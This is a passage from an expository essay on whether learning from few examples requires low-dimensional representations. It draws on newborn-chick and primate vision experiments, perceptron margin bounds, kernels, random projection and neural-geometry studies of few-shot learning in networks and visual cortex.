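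In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) drew on an experiment by Justin Wood with 35 chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in a chamber where the only object was a shape on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, this object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another. The chicks spent more time with the object they knew, even when it was shown in 11 new viewpoint ranges. They did so even when the unfamiliar object was more similar, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen than the new view of their own object was.

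In Baxter's theory, a single task does not contain enough information to determine a good representation. These chicks had seen only one object, so they must have hatched with useful features or learned them from unlabelled views of that object and the chamber.

Pandey and colleagues simulated the chamber and trained neural networks on the images a chick could have seen there. The networks were convolutional, which means that they apply the same small filters across the whole image. This builds in some knowledge of how images are organised. The researchers then fitted a linear rule to each network's features and tested it on new views, where guessing gives 50 per cent. These are the results for the training method that did best:

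| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The larger network, with more built-in structure, did better before training and gained less from it. Built-in structure and experience can therefore partly replace each other. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, got similar results with transformers, which have no built-in spatial structure. All their trained networks did at least as well as the chicks.

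This comparison favours the networks, because the linear rule learned from labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint, while the chicks had no labels and had seen only one range. When the rule learned from only one range, the networks did worse, but still well above chance. The chicks also depend on a particular kind of experience, since they fail to recognise the object from new views if it moves too fast while they are learning it.

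Research on monkeys also suggests a mixture of innate structure and experience. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) describes monkeys that saw no faces for a year because their carers wore masks. They developed brain regions that respond to hands, bodies and scenes, but none for faces. Yet *Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques still preferred to look at faces after several months without seeing one. They may be born with a rough template for faces, which experience then refines.

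A defender of Baxter can accept all this, since evolution has also operated across many related tasks over many generations. Innate structure weakens the idea that each learner extracts the representation from other tasks, but it does not contradict any of the four premises. It also does not determine the number of features, because a chick could hatch with ten useful features or ten thousand.

### How many images are in one example

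A person's first viewing of a new object may last half a minute, while the object moves. At ten images per second, the rate that Pandey, Wood and Wood used, 30 seconds gives 300 images. If a chick watched its object for only an hour a day, it would receive about 250,000 images in a week. In the 2024 experiments by Pandey and colleagues, the best network stopped improving at around 20,000 images, which is 33 minutes of viewing at the same rate.

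Infants also see few everyday objects of each kind, but they see them from many sides and in many places. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings from cameras worn by 14 infants at 87 mealtimes. On average, one object accounted for 48 per cent of an infant's views of a category such as cups, and three objects for 78 per cent. In an earlier diary study, one boy's "ducks" were mainly a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. In computer experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, small training sets that mixed very similar and very different images helped networks recognise new objects.

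But 300 successive images are not worth 300 independent examples. If a learner averages $n$ views, and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, they reduce random error as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent views. For 300 views this is about 10 if the correlation is 0.1, and about 2 if it is 0.5. A long look at something that hardly changes therefore adds little. This agrees with the face experiments, in which six frames from one video were no better than one.

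In another experiment, Lee and DiCarlo removed the extra views by having 70 people learn to distinguish pairs of new objects from still images, each shown for about a fifth of a second and never repeated. Accuracy was 65 per cent after one image, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It rose to 75 per cent after four images and 87 per cent by the hundredth trial.

In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) gave people and neural networks the same 36 still images of three new kinds of object, in six rounds. The networks had already learned from a large collection of photographs, as a rough equivalent of adult experience. The networks needed about as much data as people did. But people could apply what they learned to new images immediately, while the networks first improved on the training images and only later on new ones. Only seven of the 12 human participants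 remained after exclusions.

Rich viewing therefore weakens premise 1, because some famous cases of learning from "one object" involve thousands of images. But learning from few examples still needs an explanation, because people learn something from a single still image, and in the Omniglot tests they made few errors when recognising new characters from one drawing.

### Adding features or adding logic

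A learner may also need few examples because it knows what form a class can take, as did the program that learned characters as sequences of pen strokes. Suppose the class is "people with a beard and no glasses". A learner that expects classes to be short combinations of features, using "and", "or" and "not", has relatively few possibilities to consider, even if it can see many other features.

*Adapting to High Dimensional Concept Space with Metalearning* (Gupta, 2025) tested neural networks on classes of this kind. The inputs had 8, 16 or 32 yes-or-no features, and a grammar combined some of them into rules with up to three, five or seven levels of nesting. The networks were first trained on thousands of rules, then had to learn each new rule from five positive and five negative examples.

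Deeper nesting made little difference to the networks that had practised, but adding features greatly reduced their performance. With 32 features, every method performed worse, and only one version exceeded 60 per cent accuracy. For these networks, the result supports Baxter, because having few features helped more than having a shallow rule.

However, a learner that knew more in advance could do well with the examples. Suppose it knows that the rule has the form "one feature is present and another is absent". There are 56 such rules with 8 features and 992 with 32. After five positive and five negative examples chosen at random, the expected number of wrong rules that still fit is about 0.16 with 8 features and about 1 with 32. So even with 32 features, the learner has narrowed the 992 rules to about two on average, including the correct one. Gupta's networks had to discover the form of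 the rule through practice, and did so less well as the number of features grew.

Strong expectations about form therefore challenge premise 4. They also challenge premise 2 if a "simple" output map means one with few adjustable numbers. A defender of the argument can reply that the learner still needs features such as "beard" and "glasses", and that extracting them from pixels is the hard part. This reply defends premise 3 but gives no reason to think that only a few features are available.

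### Whether the features change during learning

All these explanations assume, as Baxter's does, that the features stay fixed while the learner acquires a new class. If the features change, the learner must adjust more than the output map, and the number of features no longer indicates how many examples it needs.

Lee and DiCarlo tested the assumption by building 2,408 models, each with a fixed set of features from a neural network and a linear rule that changed after every answer. The best models matched people's average accuracy and did poorly on much the same objects. But every model did worse than people over the first five trials, which matter most for Baxter's argument. The choice of features accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in how closely the models matched people, while the choice of learning method accounted for almost none. All the learning methods adjusted the weights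 in small steps, however, so the experiment did not test whether a prototype rule or a strong prior would match people in those early trials.

Brain recordings show that long training does change the features. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) recorded from three monkeys trained to distinguish eight objects and three untrained monkeys. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area important for recognising objects. The typical recording site was 63 per cent more selective for particular objects in the trained monkeys than in the untrained ones, and a linear rule applied to the recordings distinguished the objects 23 per cent better.

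Even so, a linear rule applied to enough sites in the untrained monkeys could match the trained monkeys' behaviour. The necessary information was therefore present before training, as Baxter's scheme requires. Training made that information easier to use for the eight objects but did not help significantly with new ones, although that comparison involved only one monkey from each group. The change therefore looks more like an adjustment to particular classes than an improvement in a representation shared by all classes.

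*Gradual change of cortical representations with growing visual expertise for synthetic shapes* (Kakaei and Braun, 2024) tracked the brain activity of eight people as they became familiar with new rotating shapes. They saw 15 shapes about 216 times each, mixed with others that appeared only once, and judged whether each shape was familiar. Their accuracy rose from 50 to 85 per cent over the first 600 presentations, or about 36 of each repeated shape. Brain activity distinguished the 15 shapes from the beginning and did not distinguish them better with learning, but the responses to familiar and new shapes became more distinct. Apparently, the brain already had features that could identify the shapes, and learning added information about which ones were familiar.

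Other changes depend on the task. *Distributed Neural Plasticity for Shape Learning in the Human Visual Cortex* (Kourtzi, Betts and colleagues, 2005) found that training increased brain responses to shapes that were hard to see against their background, but reduced responses in higher visual areas to shapes that stood out. Features can also change without labels. In monkey experiments described in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, normal viewing helped neurons recognise an object at different sizes, while artificially altered viewing disrupted this ability.

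Fixed features are therefore a reasonable first approximation for learning a new object, but not for becoming an expert on it. None of these brain studies separates the first one to ten examples from later ones. In Kakaei and Braun's experiment, for example, people had seen each repeated shape about 12 times by the end of the first ten-minute run.

### Which classes should be hard to learn

Fast learning fits several explanations, so failures to learn may be more informative. Each explanation predicts difficulty with different classes:

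| Explanation | Premise it challenges | Classes that should be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Few features | None | Those that differ only in ways the features omit |
| Invariance | 4 | Those that differ only in position or orientation |
| Innate structure | None | Those unlike anything the species evolved to recognise |
| Rich examples | 1 | Any class shown in a single still image |
| Expected form | 4, and 2 on a narrow reading | Those with no short description |

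The prediction for few features is the most distinctive, because it implies that some physically different faces should look the same. Suppose that people have only 50 features for faces, and a researcher alters a face in 200 independent ways. If the alterations are small, the features can register at most 50 independent combinations of them. At least 150 other combinations would leave every feature almost unchanged, so people could not learn to tell the resulting faces apart however many examples they saw. Similarly, people have only three kinds of cone for colour vision, so they cannot distinguish some mixtures of light that differ greatly in their wavelengths. A large family of faces that look identical but differ physically as much as ordinary faces do would be much stronger evidence for low dimension than fast learning is.

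Japanese listeners' trouble telling "r" from "l" suggests that their representation of speech is weak along one direction, but it does not show that the representation has few directions. Simple images can also be hard to learn. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which newborn chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. The number of features does not explain this difference, but a visual system set up to process solid surfaces might.

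To separate the effect of simple output maps from that of expectations about form, researchers could teach people a class such as "a beard or glasses, but not both". This class occupies two opposite corners of the square formed by the two features, so a linear rule on those features would fail with any number of examples. A learner that expects short logical rules could succeed with a few. If people learn such a class quickly, either their output maps are not linear or their representation has an extra feature for the combination. In the second case, the additional feature would make a simple rule possible.

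## Simple output maps on representations that are not low-dimensional

A longer list of features can make the output map simpler. An example is the class "a beard or glasses, but not both", a pattern called exclusive-or. In the table, +1 means a person has the feature and −1 means they do not. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Beard | Glasses | Product | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
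| +1 | +1 | +1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | no |

The members of the class occupy opposite corners of a square, so no linear rule on the first two columns can separate them from the non-members. With the product of those columns as a third feature, the learner can identify members by checking whether the product is negative.

Baxter conceded this possibility in the 1996 footnote. The representation now has three features instead of two, but the output map is simpler. The product adds no information, because it can be computed from the other two features, but it moves the points so that a flat boundary can separate the classes.

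The same method works for photographs. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that a linear rule can draw curved boundaries if its features include products of the original inputs. A photograph of 10,000 pixels has about 50 million features, counting the pixels and all products of two pixels. In the worst case, a linear rule on that many features needs tens of millions of examples. Whether a few are enough depends on how the examples are arranged.

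### Why easy separation is not enough

Thomas Cover's report also gives a formula for how many ways a linear rule can label a set of points. For $N$ points and $d$ features, the number is

$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The formula applies when no $d$ of the points are linearly dependent, which is almost always true of points scattered at random. It also requires the boundary to pass through the origin, so an adjustable threshold counts as one more feature.

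The proof adds one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points that a linear rule can produce allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so $C(N,d-1)$ labellings allow both labels. Therefore $C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1)$, and repeating the step gives the formula.

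For the four people in the table, two features and a threshold can produce $C(4,3)=14$ of the 16 possible labellings. The missing two are exclusive-or and its opposite. Adding the product of the two features as a third feature gives all $C(4,4)=16$.

A linear rule can generally produce every labelling of a set of points if there are no more points than features, and exactly half of the labellings if there are twice as many points as features. A learner with 10,000 features and ten examples can therefore always find a linear rule that fits, so the fit is no evidence that the rule will work on new cases.

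Cover made this precise by calling a new point ambiguous if two linear rules that both fit all the examples give it different labels. These are the figures for 50 features, when the labels are a random choice from those that a linear rule can produce:

| Examples | Labellings a linear rule can produce | Chance that a new point is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% |
| 150 | 0.002% | 47% |
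| 550 | almost none | 10% |

With 10,000 features, every percentage in the table would be 100. Cover (1965) concluded that ambiguity remains likely until the number of examples exceeds the capacity of the rules, which here is two examples per feature. Adding features makes the problem worse, but a learner with ten examples is still likely to face ambiguity with only 50 features.

The number of possible labellings can depend on the dimension of the data rather than the number of stored features. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to data with low-dimensional structure. If all the photographs lie in a flat 50-dimensional part of the space of 10,000 pixels, the count is the same as for 50 features. Curved surfaces that spread over more directions allow more labellings. The paper also proves that a new point's label stays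 ambiguous, however many examples there are, if the point comes from a part of the data that extends in directions the examples do not cover. Front views of Jon might therefore never determine the label of his profile.

### Margins and the perceptron

Cover's analysis deliberately ignored that, in ordinary learning, members of a class tend to bunch together and training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the classes. Both tendencies can produce a large margin. If every data point lies within a radius $r$ of the origin and at least a distance $\rho$ from the boundary, the margin is $\rho/r$.

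The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, is a simple method for learning a linear rule:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. For each example, multiply the features by the weights and add the results. Answer "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative.
3. After a wrong answer or a total of zero, add the example's features to the weights if the correct answer was "yes", and subtract them if it was "no".

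On the exclusive-or table with all three features, the first row gives a total of zero, so the weights become (−1, −1, −1). The second and third rows then give correct answers. The fourth row gives a total of 1, but the answer should be "no", so its features are subtracted and the weights become (0, 0, −2). All four answers are now correct, after two mistakes.

In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that the number of mistakes $M$ can never exceed

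$$M\le\left(\frac r\rho\right)^2$$

if some boundary through the origin separates the examples with this margin. In the exclusive-or case, $r^2$ is 3 and $\rho$ is 1, so the limit is three mistakes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof. Let $w$ be the perceptron's weights and $v$ a list of weights of length 1 for a boundary that has the margin.

1. Each correction moves $w$ at least $\rho$ further in the direction of $v$, because every example lies at least $\rho$ from the boundary on its correct side. After $M$ mistakes, $v\cdot w\ge M\rho$.
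2. Each correction raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $r^2$. The perceptron corrects itself only when $w$ does not already point towards the right answer, so the old weights and the correction do not reinforce each other. After $M$ mistakes, $|w|\le\sqrt M\,r$.
3. Since $v$ has length 1, $v\cdot w$ cannot exceed $|w|$. So $M\rho\le\sqrt M\,r$, which gives the bound.

The proof does not depend on the number of features. With a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.2, the perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes, whether the data have a hundred dimensions or a million. A few badly placed examples raise this limit but do not remove it. If two examples lie on the wrong side of the boundary by the full margin, and all the others lie on the correct side by at least the margin, a version of the bound that Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove allows up to 49 mistakes.

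A limit on mistakes also limits the number of examples needed. According to *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection* (Blum, 2006), 250 examples with a margin of 0.2 are enough to reduce the expected error to 10 per cent. A bound in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) requires about 1,700 examples to guarantee that error with 95 per cent confidence. Neither figure depends on the number of features, but both are more than a few examples. With a margin of 0.5, the perceptron makes at most four mistakes, and Blum's figure falls to 40 examples.

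Extra features can still make learning harder by adding variation, which increases the radius and shrinks the margin. In the earlier case of two symbols, the centres lie ten units apart and each class has a variance of 1 along 50 other directions. If the origin is midway between the centres, a typical point has a squared length of 25 + 50 = 75 and lies 5 units from the boundary, so the limit is about 75/25 = 3 mistakes. With 10,000 such directions, the limit rises to about 400. But if the total variance of 50 is divided evenly among the 10,000 directions, the limit stays at about 3, even though each class now has an effective dimension of 10,000.

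A linear rule can also learn slowly when the intrinsic dimension is low. The black dot moving along a row of 100 pixels has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and a linear rule can separate its positions in any way. But the images are at right angles to one another, so the best possible margin is only 0.1, and the limit is 100 mistakes, one for each position. What a learner finds out about some positions doesn't help it with the others. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear rule to learn quickly.

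### Kernels

The perceptron's weights are a sum of the examples it got wrong, each added or subtracted. To classify a new image, a learner can therefore compare it with each of those examples, by multiplying the two lists of features item by item and adding the products. A kernel is a function that gives the result of this comparison without computing the features. One of the simplest is

$$K(x,y)=(1+x\cdot y)^2$$

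With two inputs, this kernel gives the same result as comparing two lists of six features, each with a fixed scale: a constant, both inputs, both squares, and the product that solves exclusive-or. For photographs of 10,000 pixels, it is equivalent to comparing about 50 million features, but the computer only has to compare the pixels and square a number. This keeps the computation small, and large margins reduce the number of examples needed.

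The choice of kernel still matters. A kernel that equals 1 for two identical images and 0 for any other pair makes any labelling separable, but it has the same problem as the moving dot. A useful kernel must give high values to pairs of images from the same class, so choosing a kernel is much like choosing a representation.

Blum shows how to build features from a kernel and a sample of unlabelled images. Each feature of a new image is its similarity, as measured by the kernel, to one image in the sample. If the classes have a margin of 0.2 under the kernel, a sample of 2,240 images is enough to give 95 per cent confidence that some linear rule on these features has an error of at most 10 per cent. The learner needs labels only to find that rule.

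### Compressing a million features

Defenders of the low-dimensional view can reply that data with a large margin are compressible. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a random projection to far fewer dimensions nearly preserves the distances between the points in a set. In such a projection, each new feature is a sum of all the old features with random weights, for example +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss. In *An Algorithmic Theory of Learning* (2006), Arriaga and Vempala applied this idea to classes with large margins and showed that the number of examples needed to learn them does not depend on the number of original features.

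The required dimension follows from a version of the theorem that Blum quotes. After projection to $k$ features, a squared distance changes by more than a fraction $\eta$ with probability at most

$$2e^{-(\eta^2-\eta^3)k/4}$$

Suppose every example has length 1 and the margin is 0.2. An example can cross the boundary only if one of two squared distances changes by more than 20 per cent: its distance from the tip of the weight vector, or from the point opposite that tip. The chance of crossing is therefore at most $4e^{-0.008k}$, which falls to 1 per cent at $k=749$. The table gives the results for three margins:

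| Margin | Most mistakes the perceptron can make | Features that keep 99% of examples on the correct side, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 192 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 749 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2,663 |

These are guarantees, and fewer features are usually enough. If the errors from projection follow a bell curve, about 140 features are enough for a margin of 0.2. The calculation does not depend on the original number of features, so the result is the same for 10,000 or a million.

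The projection does not have to be designed for a particular task. *On the Perceptron's Compression* (2018) explains that one projection can preserve every large-margin division of a set of images at once, much as Baxter wanted one representation to serve every task. It repeats Arriaga and Vempala's example of a large-margin task, telling an elephant from a dog, which is much easier than telling an African elephant from an Indian one.

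Blum concluded that a problem with a large margin is "really" a low-dimensional problem. If so, Baxter conceded too much. Whenever a linear rule works with a large margin on a huge representation, a much shorter list of features would work almost as well. This supports premise 4 as a claim about which representations are possible.

It does not support the stronger claim in Baxter's footnote that people must be using such a representation. A brain could keep all million features and learn just as fast, because the limit of 25 mistakes holds without any compression. Projection reduces the storage and computation needed, but not the number of examples. The large margin explains both why learning is fast and why a short list is possible.

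The meaning of "low-dimensional" has also changed. Eye distance and nose length describe faces, whereas the figure of 749 depends only on the margin and would be the same for letters or spoken words. That figure is also not always low relative to the original number of features, since a representation that started with 100 would not get any shorter.

Random directions give the low-dimensional view better support when there are many classes. In the earlier example of people on a circle, two features could in principle separate any number of people, but only with tiny margins. Suppose instead that a representation turns all photographs of a person into one point at a distance of 1 from the origin, and that the points for eight billion people lie in random directions. With $k$ features, the chance that two given people are less than 60 degrees apart is at most $e^{-k/8}$. There are about $3.2\times10^{19}$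 pairs of people, so with 360 features the expected number of pairs that close is less than one. At least one arrangement therefore has no such pairs, and there a linear rule can separate each person from everyone else with a margin of 0.25. A few hundred features are enough for everyone alive, provided the representation has already removed the effects of light, pose and expression.

### More features than examples

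Statisticians have studied a related problem, predicting a number from more features than there are examples. Many lists of weights then fit the examples perfectly. Suppose the only example has features (3, 1) and the correct answer is 10. The weights (0, 10) and (3, 1) both fit. Minimum-norm fitting uses the list with the smallest sum of squares, which here is (3, 1). *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that gradient descent also reaches this solution if all the weights start at zero.

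If all the features vary equally and independently, having many of them makes it much harder to learn from few examples. Ten examples determine the true weights along only ten directions. On average, the fitted weights therefore capture 20 per cent of the true weights' squared length with 50 features, but only 0.1 per cent with 10,000.

Extra features do much less harm if most of them vary only faintly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions under which minimum-norm fitting predicts well even though it reproduces every random error in the examples. Suppose $k$ directions vary strongly and the rest faintly. Leaving out constants, the harm from random errors in $n$ examples, as a share of the variance of those errors, is about

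$$\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}$$

where $R_k$ is the participation ratio of the faint directions. With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 1,000 equally faint ones, the result is 1.01. With 100,000 equally faint directions and the same total variance, it is 0.02. The extra features help because fitting the random errors changes the weights mainly along the faint directions. When there are enough of these, a new item has little in common with the old ones along them, and the changes hardly affect its prediction.

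These results depend on how the data vary. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derived similar conditions for other ways of measuring the size of the weights. But the 2026 paper found that, for some of these measures, the results can be very different for data that follow a bell curve than for data that don't. The theorems are also about predicting a number, whereas a classifier only has to get the sign right.

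The guarantee also requires the total variance, divided by the variance of the strongest direction, to be small compared with the number of examples. If each of the ten strong directions has a variance of 1 and the faint ones add 10 in total, this ratio is 20, which is small compared with 1,000 examples but not with ten. The guarantee would cover ten examples only if most of the variation lay along very few directions, even in a representation with 100,000 features.

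## What brains and trained networks show about dimension and few-example learning

A simple rule can learn quickly in a representation with thousands of features if the examples of each class are well arranged there. Researchers have to measure whether real classes are arranged this way, because it cannot be proved from theorems. They can do this in trained networks and, less completely, in brains.

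### Coatis and numbats

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied ResNet50, a network trained to name 1,000 kinds of thing in photographs, such as bees and acorns. They kept fixed the 2,048 features that the network computes from each photograph, and chose 1,000 kinds that were not part of its training, such as the coati and the numbat, two small mammals. For each pair of new kinds, they applied the prototype rule to the features of a few photographs of each.

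With one example of each kind, the rule was right 92.0 per cent of the time on average, and with five, 98.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With five examples, the same rule reached only 66 per cent on raw pixels and 56 per cent on the features of an untrained network. The test is easier than the Omniglot one, where people had to choose among 20 characters, so the scores are not comparable.

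This is an example of Baxter's scheme. Networks that were better at naming the original kinds were also better at learning new ones, and training on more kinds helped, as the theory of learning from many tasks predicts. SimCLR, a network that learns from unlabelled images, also did well, so the training did not need labels.

The rule can also work without example photographs of a new kind. Sorscher and colleagues took lists of numbers that describe words, computed from which words occur together in text. They found the rotation, shift and change of scale that best matched the lists for the names of the 1,000 familiar kinds to the centres of their photographs. They then used the names of new kinds to predict their centres. Classifying with these predicted centres was 93.4 per cent accurate, slightly better than using one photograph of each kind.

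### When the nearer average is the wrong one

The prototype rule fails when a new photograph of a coati happens to lie closer to the numbat average. Sorscher and colleagues calculated how often this happens. The error on items of class $a$, when the alternative is class $b$, depends on a signal-to-noise ratio with these main terms:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac12\;\frac{S+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m}+\dfrac{O_b}{m}+O_a}}$$

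Here $m$ is the number of examples of each class, and $R_a^2$ and $R_b^2$ are the total variances of the two classes around their centres. The ratio determines the error, which is the share of a bell curve that lies more than that many standard deviations above the mean. A ratio of 0 gives an error of 50 per cent, 1 gives 16 per cent and 2 gives about 2 per cent.

The signal $S$ is the squared distance between the two class centres, divided by $R_a^2$. The error falls as the classes move apart relative to their spread.

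The other term in the numerator is a bias against the more varied class. A single example of a varied class usually lies far from its centre, so new items of both classes tend to be closer to the example of the compact class. Suppose class $a$ has twice the variance of class $b$ and the signal is 0.5. With one example, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the rule does no better than guessing on class $a$. With five examples, it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Accuracy can be just as uneven for real classes. After one example each of two flowers, the rule recognised 87 per cent of prairie gentians but only 44 per cent of plumbagos.

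$O_a$ and $O_b$ measure the overlap between signal and noise, which is how much each class varies along the line joining the two centres. More examples do not reduce $O_a$, because some coatis look like numbats however well the centre is estimated. If the classes have equal variance, the signal is 0.5, and a tenth of the variance lies along this line, then the error never falls below about 13 per cent.

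The remaining quantity, $D_a$, is the dimension of class $a$, measured by the participation ratio. A higher dimension reduces the noise and therefore the error, which looks like the opposite of what Baxter proposed.

The formula closely predicted the network's error on pairs of new classes, although it simplifies each class to an ellipsoid. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* has since applied the theory to categories of concepts in the language model Llama 3 8B, where the geometry changes from layer to layer in ways particular to language models.

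### Ten directions or fifty

If the two classes have equal variance and there is no overlap, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac S2\sqrt{mD}$$

Having five times as many dimensions then lowers the error exactly as much as having five times as many examples. With a signal of 0.5, ten dimensions and one example, the error is about 21 per cent. Using 50 dimensions or five examples instead, with the other number unchanged, lowers it to about 4 per cent.

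The reason is that distances are more predictable in many dimensions. Suppose a class varies equally in $D$ directions, following a bell curve. The squared distance between two of its members typically differs from the average by a fraction $\sqrt{2/D}$, which is 45 per cent for ten directions and 20 per cent for 50. A new coati is, on average, slightly closer to the coati example than to the numbat example. With more dimensions, chance differences in distance are smaller, so the new coati is closer to the coati example more often. Averaging many examples removes the same noise, so having more dimensions helps most when examples are few.

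The earlier case of two symbols with centres five units apart also had a signal of 0.5 and a dimension of 50, but its error after one example was about 15 per cent. Both symbols varied along the same 50 directions, so a new item could resemble the wrong example by chance. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) includes a separate term for this overlap. The bell curve also adds noise, because some examples lie further from their centre than others.

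None of this simply refutes Baxter. $D$ counts the directions in which one class varies, and the benefit appears only if the total variance stays the same. The table starts from ten directions and a signal of 0.5, with one example of each class, and changes the number of directions in two ways:

| Directions of variation | Error if the total variance stays the same | Error if the variance in each direction stays the same |
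|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 10 | 21% | 21% |
| 50 | 4% | 36% |

The formula is less accurate for as few as two directions. Extra directions spread the variation more thinly if the total stays the same. But if each direction keeps its variance, extra directions add variation, and the signal shrinks faster than the higher dimension can compensate. Removing a nuisance such as position or lighting from the features therefore helps, even though it lowers $D$. In his thesis, Baxter asked for a representation that removes such nuisances. By the formula, this is the best outcome, since a class with no variation would produce no errors.

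Nor is $D$ the number of features. Although the network has 2,048 features, Sorscher and colleagues estimated a typical $D$ of about 35. They also worked out what happens if the rule can use only $M$ of the features, chosen at random:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(M)=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_\infty}{\sqrt{1+D/M}}$$

With 200 features and a dimension of 35, the ratio falls by only 8 per cent, which would raise an error of 1.4 per cent on a pair of classes to about 2.1 per cent. A representation one tenth as long would thus do nearly as well. This suggests that Baxter's short list of features is possible, much as random projection did for classes with large margins.

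Dimension also affects which simple rule works best. In the network's features, the nearest-neighbour rule outperforms the prototype rule only with more than about $e^{D/10}$ examples of each class, or about 33 when the dimension $D$ is 35. A linear rule that maximises the margin did about as well as the prototype rule with up to about eight examples, and better with more.

### The rule applied to monkey recordings

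Sorscher and colleagues then applied the prototype rule to recordings from macaques. The monkeys had looked at 64 computer-generated objects, each in 50 images that varied its position, size, orientation and background. The recordings came from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the same general area as the face patches that Chang and Tsao studied, and from 88 sites in V4, an earlier visual area.

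| Features | Accuracy with five examples of each object |
|---|---|
| V4 | 69% |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 84% |
| AlexNet, an older network | 80% |
| ResNet50 | 93% |

The formula again predicted the errors well, and pairs of objects that were hard to tell apart using the recordings also tended to be hard for the networks.

The researchers applied the rule to recordings from the monkeys, averaged over about 50 presentations of each image to reduce noise. The monkeys were not learning these objects from five examples themselves. The result shows that inferior temporal cortex contains features from which a very simple rule could learn quickly, but not whether the monkey's brain uses that rule. Sorscher and colleagues proposed a test in which people learn the same new kinds of object. If people use something like the prototype rule, they should find the same pairs difficult and make the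 same lopsided errors, such as those with the two flowers.

The representation of one object in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex had an estimated dimension of about 12, compared with about 35 for a class in ResNet50. In the networks, the dimension of a class rises steeply in the early layers and falls in the last ones, whereas in the monkeys it was lowest in V4 and then rose. A brain and a network can therefore perform similarly on a test of learning from few examples even though they represent classes differently.

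### How many dimensions mouse and human visual cortex use

Other researchers measured the dimension of the brain's response to all images together, which is the dimension of the domain. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reported on recordings from large groups of neurons in awake mice. The variance of the responses along the $n$th principal component was proportional to $1/n$, so the second component had half the variance of the first and the hundredth had a hundredth of it. Natural images have a similar pattern of variance, but the $1/n$ pattern in the mice's responses remained after the researchers removed the pattern from the images.

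Whether this counts as high-dimensional depends on the measure. If 2,800 components follow the pattern exactly, the largest 1,200 or so account for 90 per cent of the variance, but the participation ratio is only about 44.

The measured dimension also depends on the number of images shown. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed recordings of about 10,000 neurons from this work. It reports that the original analysis found a dimension of about 30 when the mice saw 32 images and about 1,000 when they saw 2,800. The 32 images limited how high the measured dimension could be, as the 115 photographs did in Sirovich and Kirby's study of faces.

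*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) used methods designed for noisy recordings with more neurons than trials. It found that the variance falls faster after the early components, so the representation is "substantially lower-dimensional" than the 2019 work had suggested. It also found that the leading components carry information about images much more reliably than single neurons do.

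In people, the evidence for high dimension comes from brain scans of eight volunteers who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, counted only variation that reappeared when a person saw the same image again. By pooling neighbouring components, they detected such variation across nearly 10,000 dimensions, many of them shared between people. The researchers concluded that visual cortex has no definite dimension below the number of its neurons, and that discarding the dimensions past any cutoff loses information about the image.

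The faint components may record details that a rule for recognising Jon should ignore, such as the exact position of a leaf in the background. The mouse recordings also came from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, where the brain has probably discarded little. High dimension across the whole domain is therefore compatible with a short list of features for telling people apart, but it counts against the idea that the brain compresses everything it sees into a few dimensions before recognising anything.

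### Networks with more dimensions predict the brain better

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, compared 568 layers from networks trained in different ways. They measured each layer's effective dimension on 10,000 photographs, then used weighted sums of its features to predict recordings from the monkey inferior temporal cortex. Layers with a higher effective dimension better predicted the responses to new images, even among layers at the same depth with the same number of features. They found a similar pattern in human brain scans.

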